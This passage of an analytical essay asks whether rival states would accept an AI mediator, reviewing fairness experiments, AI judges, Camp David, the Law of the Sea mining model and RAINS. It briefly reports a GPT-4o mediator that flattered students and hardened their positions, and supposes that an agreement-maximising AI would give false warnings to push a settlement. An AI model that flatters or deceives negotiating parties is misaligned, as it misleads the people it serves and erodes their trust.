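1. They entered their preferences privately and saw the division.
2. They read how the algorithm worked, then saw a table of everyone's points for each item and who had received it.
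3. They tried out other divisions individually, then met as a group and could change the result.

Reading how the algorithm worked did not, by itself, make people see the division as fair. Some participants were relieved to learn from the table that a person with unappealing snacks had wanted them. But 30 were unhappy to see that some people had received far more points than others, and eight found that they disagreed with the algorithm's idea of fairness. One accepted that the result was technically fair but complained, "I never got to tell them what I want." He had entered his preferences earlier in the session but evidently didn't feel that entering numbers counted as having a say.

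After the third stage, every group thought the division was fair, although only 22% of the groups had changed it. Seventeen participants said trying alternatives had shown them the limits of what was possible. Participants also learned the reasons behind the numbers by talking. When one woman said she wanted an item for her flight, another participant immediately felt the woman should have it.

Every group went through the stages in the same order, and the third stage combined a conversation with the power to change the result, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The computed scores also restricted what people felt able to do. In one group, a participant wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more. A third member objected that this would greatly reduce the giver's score, and the group left the division unchanged. Eleven participants found it difficult to go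 against the scores. Delegations might have the same difficulty with a computed first draft.

States would also find the table hard to copy, because it showed everyone's points. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the points secret, but it wouldn't explain to a sceptical legislator why the other side got what it did. The proof would be more like the description of the algorithm, which had little effect on its own.

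Both studies are old by the standards of AI. Spliddit took numbers and returned a division, while a language model can ask people for their reasons and answer their objections. Lee and colleagues thought their findings were unlikely to apply to neural networks.

### AI judges and arbitrators

Newer research has looked more at judges and arbitrators, usually by asking people to rate decisions about somebody else. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret, so being heard seems to help even when the judge is an AI. People seemed to rate human judges as fairer mainly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough, a belief that may weaken as AI improves.

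Involving a human also makes a procedure seem fairer. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people about procedures for policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Each person rated the fairness of one way of dividing the work between a human and an algorithm, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who makes the decision | Average fairness |
|---|---|
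| A human who always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The differences were small, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint. The difference between a human working alone and one who usually relied on the algorithm was not statistically significant.

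Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to judge the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human hardly scrutinized it. The gap closed fully for White and conservative participants but only partly for some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 264 participants rated decisions made jointly by a human and an AI much like human ones.

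The American Arbitration Association already uses this arrangement. According to its article *The AI Arbitrator*, the AI analyses the case and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. The cases tend to be small and simple, with no live witnesses, and both parties must agree at the outset to use the system. According to the article, cynics will say that the human just rubber-stamps the draft. The experiments suggest that much of the public would consider the procedure fair even if that were true. Two states could therefore make an AI mediator look fairer by having a respected diplomat present its proposals, but a diplomat who barely read them would not correct any bias in them.

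### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes choose an algorithm over a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), an online experiment, participants earned tokens by luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between them and a partner. The human had no stake in the result and was told to be fair. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people surveyed about fair divisions. Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time.

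Distrust of the human does not seem to have been the reason. In some sessions, participants learned which of two paintings they, their partner and the human decision-maker each preferred. Shared tastes can lead people to favour their own group, yet the algorithm was no more popular when participants had this information. However, liking the same painting is a much weaker reason for bias than a military alliance, so a state might still choose an AI mediator because it distrusted every available human.

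Chugunova and Luhan found that participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, after controlling for the final distribution of tokens. Participants' ratings did not depend on whether they got the decision-maker they had chosen. Two states that agree to use an AI mediator could therefore still dislike what it proposes.

Consistency with a recognized principle of fairness mattered more. People rated a decision that followed no such principle nearly 1.4 points lower, whoever made it, but they did not rate a decision lower for following a principle other than their own. This is the best experimental evidence for computing a settlement. States that disagree about the right rule might still accept a treaty that consistently follows one, and a treaty drafted over months may not follow any. But people also gave ratings about 0.9 points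 lower when they lost tokens, so consistency alone may not persuade the losing side.

Other research suggests that an algorithm's appeal depends on the human alternative. In one study that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture suggesting that few local officers were Black. In another, students rated an algorithm as fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a US study in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities were more open to AI ones. States choosing a mediator may be more like these groups than like people who trust the human judge. If every human candidate comes from a country that one side distrusts, an AI only needs to look less biased than those candidates.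 An AI built by one of the rival states would have trouble meeting even that standard.

### Preparing people for talks

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus compared an AI with professional mediators, but only in the preparation before a negotiation. In the first study, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked privately with an AI based on GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 did the same with a human mediator.

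The students' trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The groups were too small to show that people trust the two equally. The AI was also instructed to introduce itself as the mediator and to say it was an AI only if asked, so some students may have trusted it without knowing it was a machine.

The AI inferred the students' preferences with an error of 0.61, 36% lower than the professionals' 0.95. This accuracy would be useful to a mediator that computes a settlement, but the students had little reason to misstate their preferences, and a state might have many.

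The AI also flattered people more, with affirming content in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. On average, students rated the disputed issues slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points, but less important after talking to a human, by 0.36 points. An AI that did this in treaty talks could win both delegations' trust while making each less willing to compromise.

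Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. In a second study with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to about 17%. Trust rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that less flattery may mean less rapport, although the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Neither study included an actual negotiation, so we don't know whether either version would lead to better agreements.

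Some evidence from live disputes suggests that AI mediators can calm people down. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI's messages, while untrained human mediators made no significant difference. The paper does not report whether the sellers thought the mediation was fair, and a person can be calm about a bad deal. Similarly, most people in the charity experiment liked having a facilitator even though the facilitators shifted the money.

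### From participants to governments

The direct comparisons favour a procedure, or at least a computed proposal that the parties can discuss and change. But discussion may have seemed fair partly because participants were kind to each other. In the kitchen study, 14 of the 53 participants who talked made compromises for the rest of their group. A diplomat has no authority to give up inspection rights out of kindness to the other delegation. A government also has analysts who can estimate what it might have gained under another procedure, so a chance to speak is less likely to make up for a poor result.

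In the kitchen, people who usually led discussions gained the most from talking instead of using the algorithm, while people with less influence rated the two about the same. Those who led may resemble powerful states. A personality scale can't measure a state's power, but a stronger state might likewise find open-ended talks fairer than a weaker one does. If so, its opinion would be poor evidence that the talks were impartial.

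These findings probably apply better to voters than to diplomats, because voters, like the participants who rated judges and arbitrators, would be judging a procedure from a short description without having taken part in it. Voters might therefore accept a treaty that began as a computed draft if their own government's negotiators had argued over it and changed it. It is uncertain how far this applies outside the countries studied. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited in the United States, and Chugunova and Luhan recruited through a German university, so a Chinese negotiator could learn little from either experiment about opinion at home.

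## What states have accepted in past negotiations

No government has announced a treaty with a rival in which an AI acted as mediator. The closest evidence comes from older negotiations where governments worked from a mediator's drafts or relied on a computer model. These talks were not experiments, so it is hard to say what another method would have produced, but the delegations had far more to lose than people dividing snacks or chores.

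### Camp David and the American drafts

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter invited Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin to Camp David. *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994) gives American recollections of the summit. According to William Quandt, who worked on Carter's national security staff, Carter first planned something close to facilitative mediation. He expected to spend two or three days helping the leaders understand each other, and then leave the details to their foreign ministers. Quandt remembered thinking they were there for "group therapy". Sadat opened with a very tough proposal, Begin disputed dozens of points in it, and by the end of the second day of talks Carter had decided to keep the two men apart.

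Carter's team then took over the drafting. Saunders, in *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, proposed terms for the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967, and for the West Bank and Gaza. According to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the Americans gave a draft to the Israelis on September 10 and discussed it with them until three the next morning. The Americans revised it in response before Carter took Sadat through it. That evening the Egyptian foreign minister's team complained that the Americans had retreated from their earlier positions in the revised draft. It did not call Israeli settlements illegal, for example. Cyrus Vance, the U.S. secretary of state, assured them that Carter would mention the American view of the settlements in a speech, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*.

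Israel had therefore changed the text before Egypt saw it. On September 12, Carter wrote a separate draft on Sinai by hand and showed it first to Sadat, who asked for only two changes. An AI mediator could easily avoid this inequality by sending every draft to both states at the same time.

On September 13 Carter changed the method again, spending most of the day and part of the evening rewriting the overall text with one senior Egyptian, Osama el-Baz, and one senior Israeli, Aharon Barak. Each then had to persuade his own leader. Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, thought Begin accepted wording from Barak that he would never have accepted directly from Carter or Sadat. Software that drafted the same wording would not have had Barak's standing with Begin.

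Fisher and Ury count 23 drafts of Carter's Camp David text in *Getting to Yes*. Quandt remembered "some twenty versions", and an American who took part in the failed Camp David summit of 2000 wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that there were more than twenty. The figure probably depends on how one counts the two documents and the drafting committee's changes. The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* says Carter's control of the text let him lock in gains and gradually reduce the points of disagreement. By contrast, the Carnegie writer says that the summit of 2000 "ran us, or more precisely ran over us". But the Israelis and Palestinians were also very far apart in 2000, so better control of the text might not have saved those talks.

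### Where Carter went beyond procedure

The change in format from one document to two settled one of the main disputes. Egypt wanted to link peace over Sinai to progress for the Palestinians, and Israel did not. Begin refused to put both subjects in one document, and Carter persuaded Sadat to accept two that the parties could carry out independently. Most of the Egyptian delegation objected, and the foreign minister resigned before the signing. If an AI mediator offered to split a long treaty into two shorter ones, the states would need to ask what they were giving up.

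Vague wording caused trouble too. Saunders's draft would have stopped new Israeli settlements "during these negotiations", and Vance put brackets around that phrase. By the end of the summit, Carter believed Begin had promised to freeze settlements for as long as the talks on Palestinian autonomy lasted, but Begin never accepted that he had. Lewis thought this quarrel was one of the most important reasons the autonomy talks failed. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes significant gaps in the official record, especially for Carter's own meetings, and an AI mediator would keep a more complete record.

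Carter also put pressure on the leaders. When Sadat decided to leave on September 15, Carter talked him into staying. Quandt said Carter was "not above making some pretty strong threats". Also on September 15, American officials told the Israelis that the United States was ready to provide equipment they needed for their security. After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, Congress approved about $4.8 billion in loans and grants for them, including $800 million to build airbases in Israel to replace those in Sinai.

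Brookings (2016) describes how American resources could "change the calculus of benefit and risk" for each side, and doubts that Egypt and Israel would have reached agreement by themselves. In the example with states A and B, aid moves the frontier. If a third country offered each of them ten points for signing the treaty worth 70 to A and 60 to B, they would get 80 and 70, a combination no treaty between them could provide. A mediator without money or an army can only help them find the best treaty available. Carter described his role as "mediator and active negotiator", and Camp David is good evidence that enemies will work from a third party's draft, but much weaker evidence that they will do so when the third party can offer nothing else.

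### Recomputing the accord

Brams and Togman (1996) asked in *Camp David* what settlement the adjusted winner procedure would have produced. They divided the dispute into six issues and estimated how each side would have spread its 100 points across them.

| Issue | Israel's points | Egypt's points |
|---|---|---|
| Sinai | 35 | 55 |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 |
| West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 10 |
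| Linking Sinai to the Palestinian question | 10 | 5 |
| Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 |

Israel wins recognition, the West Bank and Gaza, linkage and Jerusalem, for 60 points. Egypt wins Sinai and Palestinian rights, for 75. Because Egypt is ahead, it has to give Israel part of Sinai, the item it won with the smallest ratio of its points to Israel's. If it gives up a share t of Sinai, the totals are equal when 75 − 55t = 60 + 35t, so t is one-sixth and both sides finish with about 65.8 points.

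The actual Camp David accord was quite similar to the settlement adjusted winner produces. Egypt recovered all of Sinai but accepted limits on its forces there, which can be read as a substitute for the sixth of Sinai that adjusted winner would have given Israel. Israel gained recognition, kept control of the West Bank and Gaza, and avoided both a formal link between the accord and Palestinian autonomy and any terms on Jerusalem. Egypt obtained a reference to the legitimate rights of the Palestinian people. Brams and Togman concluded that adjusted winner could probably have produced this outcome faster and in a calmer atmosphere.

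The match is less impressive than it looks, because Brams and Togman chose the points 18 years after the talks, knowing the outcome. Other guesses about the points are reasonable. Lewis described Begin as totally convinced that Israel should never leave the West Bank and Gaza. If Israel had put 40 points on that issue and only 15 on Sinai, it would have won 80 points to Egypt's 75 and would have had to give something back, such as a third of the recognition issue. Egypt would then have kept the whole Sinai issue, with no limits on its forces.

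Israel might also have misreported its points. Pacific Standard describes an example from Brams in which Israel moves 15 points from Sinai to Palestinian rights, hoping to win more. With the points in the table, this would lower Israel's true score from 65.8 to 61.9. But if Israel knew Egypt's points exactly, it could raise its true score to 74.8 by reporting 54 for Sinai, 17 for Palestinian rights and just enough to win each of the other issues.

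The six issues also leave out American aid, which may have mattered as much as some of those included. The calculation values Palestinian rights using only Egypt's and Israel's points, and a calculation can be fair only to the parties whose preferences it includes. No Palestinians took part in the real summit either, and Saunders later tried and failed to interest West Bank Palestinians, Jordan and Saudi Arabia in the accords.

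### Single texts in the Law of the Sea talks

More than 150 states took part in the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which lasted from 1973 to 1982. There were too many proposals to merge line by line, so in 1975 the chairmen of the three main committees each wrote part of an informal single negotiating text, which did not bind any state. The chairmen issued a revised text in 1976, and a composite text that combined the parts followed in 1977.

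The chairmen's control of the text soon caused a dispute. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, altered a compromise from talks led by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen. Elliot Richardson, the head of the American delegation, objected to the new terms and to how Engo had produced them. In 1978 the conference decided that changes to the text should come out of the negotiations, and that no chairman could introduce one alone unless it had widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

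This rule would suit an AI mediator well, because a program could compare each draft with the last and flag every change that no delegation had requested. This check would have caught Engo's steering, but it would not catch all steering, since a mediator can still choose between two changes that delegations did request.

### The MIT mining model

The hardest part of the treaty concerned mining lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. The conference planned an international authority to oversee the mining, and delegations disagreed about how much companies should pay it. Fisher and Ury report in *Getting to Yes* that India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none.

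J. D. Nyhart led a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that built a computer model of a mining project. Given the costs, the price of the metals and the payments to the authority, it estimated how much a company would earn and how much the authority would collect. Delegations used it to see what would happen if their proposals were adopted. The model did not recommend a fee, and its builders gave it no rule of fairness.

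The results were awkward for both sides. A company would have to pay India's $60 million fee about five years before it sold any metal. If investors could earn 15% a year elsewhere, that would be equivalent to paying about $121 million when sales began. The Indian delegate saw that such a fee could prevent mining and agreed to reconsider. But the model also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee, and the American delegation, which had got most of its information from mining companies, changed its position too.

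*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982), whose author had served in the American delegation, argues that a model can play many of a mediator's roles when it appears independent and credible. Negotiators can use it as common ground for testing proposals. They can also be "convinced" to change position without "conceding" to an opponent, much as they can by criticizing a mediator's draft.

Delegations had some reason to distrust an American model. But the team had built it outside the conference, and Quaker and Methodist groups hosted meetings where delegates could question the team. The results probably helped most, because they did not suit the US government. Rivals have little reason to believe a model that always supports its own country's position, even if its calculations are correct.

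*The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) credits the model with helping to bring consensus. Nyhart was hardly a neutral judge of this, but Fisher and Ury give a similar account, as does Sebenius. Nyhart and Samarasan also planned software that would suggest settlements as a "third-party" computer, and tools that would let negotiators build a model together. These tools were meant to make negotiators expose their assumptions and feel that the model belonged to them. Rival states could build an AI mediator together in the same way, although they would also have to watch each other for sabotage.

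The United States rejected the treaty despite the agreement on mining fees. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and objected to the whole system for governing the seabed, including limits on production and the compulsory transfer of technology. In April 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. A 1994 agreement changed the mining rules to meet many of the objections, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant when basic values or ideologies clash. A mediator may also satisfy a state's negotiators but not its next government.

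### Computed limits on acid rain

European governments went further and used a model to calculate terms. In the 1980s they were negotiating over sulphur and other pollutants that crossed their borders and damaged lakes and forests. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they took the first step in 1985 without a model. That agreement set the same target for every government, a 30% cut in sulphur emissions.

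A uniform cut is easy to defend as equal treatment, but it can waste a lot of money. Suppose two countries upwind of a lake must together remove 60 units of sulphur, and a unit from either does the same damage. Removing a unit costs €1 million in the first country and €3 million in the second. The total cost is €120 million if each removes 30 units, but only €60 million if the first removes all 60.

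The RAINS model solved this kind of problem for all of Europe. Its makers worked at IIASA, the research centre whose charter Raiffa had helped to negotiate. Schopp, Amann and colleagues (1999), in *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies*, explain how it works:

1. It estimates each country's emissions from its energy use, industry and farming.
2. It lists the ways of reducing those emissions, with their costs.
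3. It estimates how much of each country's pollution lands in each part of Europe.
4. It compares the result with the critical load, the most pollution that the local ecosystem can take over the long term without harm.

RAINS can then search for the cheapest set of cuts that meets chosen environmental targets. In simplified form, for sulphur, it minimizes

c₁(e₁) + c₂(e₂) + … + cₙ(eₙ)

where eᵢ is what country i may emit and cᵢ(eᵢ) is what it costs that country to stay within the limit. The condition is that deposition must not exceed the target in any part of Europe.

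The formula is not a bargaining solution, because it has no disagreement point and adds up costs regardless of who pays them. In the lake example, the first country pays the entire cost of the cheapest plan, even if the lake is in the second. RAINS could therefore choose a plan that left a country worse off than having no agreement, which the Nash solution would never do. RAINS users also had to choose the environmental targets, which largely determined how much everyone would have to do.

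### What governments did with the calculations

Negotiators of the 1994 sulphur protocol worked from a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between acid deposition and critical loads, and governments accepted limits somewhat short of it. Work then began on the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which covers four pollutants. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1999) reports that negotiators adopted the G5/2 scenario as a guide, on the understanding that it did not bind them to its level of ambition or to particular emission ceilings.

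The final protocol was weaker than G5/2 for every pollutant. The table gives cuts for Europe from 1990 levels, including those that Schopp and colleagues expected from laws and agreements already in force.

| Pollutant | Expected anyway by 2010 | Computed in G5/2 | Agreed at Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 60% | 73% | 63% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 26% | 45% | 40% |
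| Ammonia | 16% | 24% | 17% |

Governments accepted most of the total cuts the model had computed, but few of the cuts that G5/2 would have added to existing plans. They agreed to only three of the 13 additional percentage points for sulphur and one of the eight for ammonia. The comparison is rough because the table's columns may not cover the same countries. The forecast in the first column also predates some European rules on fuel and vehicles, so the protocol may have added even less than the table implies. Governments were willing to negotiate around a computed scenario, but they felt free to ignore much of it.

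They also argued about the model. A Belgian expert pointed to one possible bias that would demand larger cuts from small countries and another that might demand larger cuts from large ones. A French expert found the model's simulations enlightening but doubted its optimized results, and called the choice of targets at the country level arbitrary. Several other experts disagreed and said some of the French evidence was out of date. Imperial College London also ran its own model, which gave governments a partial check on IIASA.

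Governments supplied much of the information themselves. Ten submitted their own energy forecasts, and the modellers revised some emissions data after discussions with French experts. When IIASA replaced the energy forecasts with ones closer to the Kyoto climate targets, the annual cost of meeting the same environmental goals fell from €8.5 billion to €4.8 billion. A government that wanted an easier ceiling would therefore have had a reason to choose its forecast strategically.

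IIASA says it delivered about 900 copies of RAINS to governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries, so a suspicious government could run the model itself and try other assumptions. IIASA also says that nobody could have negotiated the four-pollutant agreement without a model like RAINS, which is a strong claim from the institute that built it. But governments with very different interests kept using the model for years, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought it was rigged.

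The parties to these talks were mostly not military rivals, and they agreed that acid rain was a problem. Rivals negotiating over AI might not even agree on which risks to reduce. They could still use a model as the Europeans did, by choosing goals politically, calculating how to reach them cheaply, and bargaining over who does what.

### Whether the mediator has to be neutral

At Camp David, Egypt accepted the United States as mediator even though it was Israel's main supporter. The political scientist Saadia Touval studied attempts to mediate between Israel and its Arab neighbours in *The Peace Brokers* (1982), and argued that a mediator need not be impartial. States accept a mediator because they expect to do better with one than without one. A mediator close to one side may be able to obtain concessions from that side, which is why Egypt could welcome the United States.

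This argument offers little support for an AI mediator. The United States could influence Israel because Israel relied on American weapons and money. Software that favours State A has no such influence over A, so B would face the disadvantages of a biased mediator without getting concessions from A. No third country has that kind of influence over both the United States and China either.

Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) makes a different argument, about whether a state believes what the mediator tells it. Suppose B can accept the treaty worth 70 to A and 60 to B, or hold out for one worth 50 to A and 71.4 to B. A would probably give in, but has a 10% chance of walking out and leaving both with nothing. B expects about 64.3 points from holding out, more than the 60 from accepting, so it holds out.

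In Kydd's model, a state takes advice to make concessions only from a mediator that is effectively on its side. Suppose the mediator knows whether A would walk out. If it cares only about getting an agreement, it will tell B that A is about to leave whether or not this is true, because the warning would make B settle. B can work this out, so it ignores the warning. A mediator that wants B to do well gives the warning only when it is true, so B believes it and the talks never fail.

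An AI trained to produce as many agreements as possible would have the same problem as Kydd's neutral mediator, which lies because it wants peace above all else. An AI trained to be honest might avoid this problem, but the states would need some way to confirm its honesty. The safer conclusion is that each state should also have its own adviser, like the delegates in Forethought's sketch, to tell it when a concession is worthwhile.

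Isak Svensson's *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007) examined civil wars fought between 1989 and 2003. It found that mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect. Svensson argues that a government gives rebels legitimacy and time by negotiating and fears they will exploit both, so a mediator on its side can reassure it. Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with detailed provisions such as power-sharing and security guarantees. This may be because neutral mediators are in more of a hurry to end the fighting, while biased ones want to protect the side they favour.

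These results may partly reflect which mediators take on which wars. A friend of the government may offer to help only when the government is already willing to settle. Civil wars are also a poor model for two nuclear powers with no common authority above them. The research still undermines the assumption that states always prefer the most neutral mediator available, but its explanations depend on protection, influence and loyalty, which software cannot supply by itself. An AI mediator would have to earn acceptance in some other way, most obviously by being even-handed.

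### Fair talks and fair terms

Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman have asked whether fairness in the talks or in the terms matters more. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (2011), they rated 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s on how far the terms relied on equality, proportionality, compensation or need. They also rated how well each agreement lasted over five years. Difficult conflicts usually led to less durable agreements, but this effect was weaker when principles of justice were central to the terms. Equality accounted for most of that reduction.

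In *Equality Matters* (2012), Albin and Druckman also examined the procedure, asking whether the talks were transparent, represented the parties fairly, treated them fairly and let them agree voluntarily. Fairer talks tended to lead to terms based on equality, and those terms tended to last. Equality in the terms explained the link between fair talks and durable agreements, even when one side was more powerful. In *Procedures matter* (2014), they found that fair procedures also went with more effective agreements in bilateral and multilateral trade talks.

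Sixteen agreements is a small sample, and easier conflicts may produce both fair talks and lasting peace. But if the pattern is real, a fair procedure helps peace last mainly because it leads to fairer terms, so states have reason to care about the settlement as well as the process.

Equality in a treaty also differs from equality in a formula. Albin and Druckman looked for equal treatment and equal shares that an outsider could recognize in the text. For A and B, the most visibly equal treaty splits both issues in half and gives each state 50 points. Neither Nash's rule nor adjusted winner would select it, because it is inefficient. A state might still prefer the even split if it expected its legislature to reject a treaty that gave the other side everything on chips. A mediator that calculates could show the states both treaties and how many points they would give up by choosing the one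 that looks equal.

### How states use AI now

By late 2026, at least one negotiator had described using AI in talks between enemies, but only to help his own side. Kirill Dmitriev, President Vladimir Putin's special envoy and head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, told an AI conference in Moscow on November 27 that AI helps him prepare for peace talks with Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (2026). He gave the example of asking it how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and argue for its concerns more convincingly. 24 Kanal's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026) reports that he analyses drafts of the agreement this way.

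Dmitriev did not name the model, and he had a reason to sound enthusiastic because he was speaking at an event hosted by a Russian bank that develops AI. There is no evidence that the AI improved any draft from Russia's point of view, or that Ukraine accepted the changes. But his statement is plausible, because a negotiator can ask a chatbot for better arguments without anyone's permission. Since a shared mediator needs the consent of both sides, AI will probably enter most peace talks first as an adviser to one side, and any neutral system will probably receive drafts that each side's AI has already worked on.

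In talks about AI itself, the United States and China have both insisted on human control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China called in its account of the meeting for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

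None of these statements mentions mediation, but two governments that want a human involved in every military decision are unlikely to let an AI arbitrator limit their chips or open their computing sites to inspectors. An AI mediator whose proposals they can refuse is compatible with what both have said, whether it calculates those proposals or only maintains the draft agreement.
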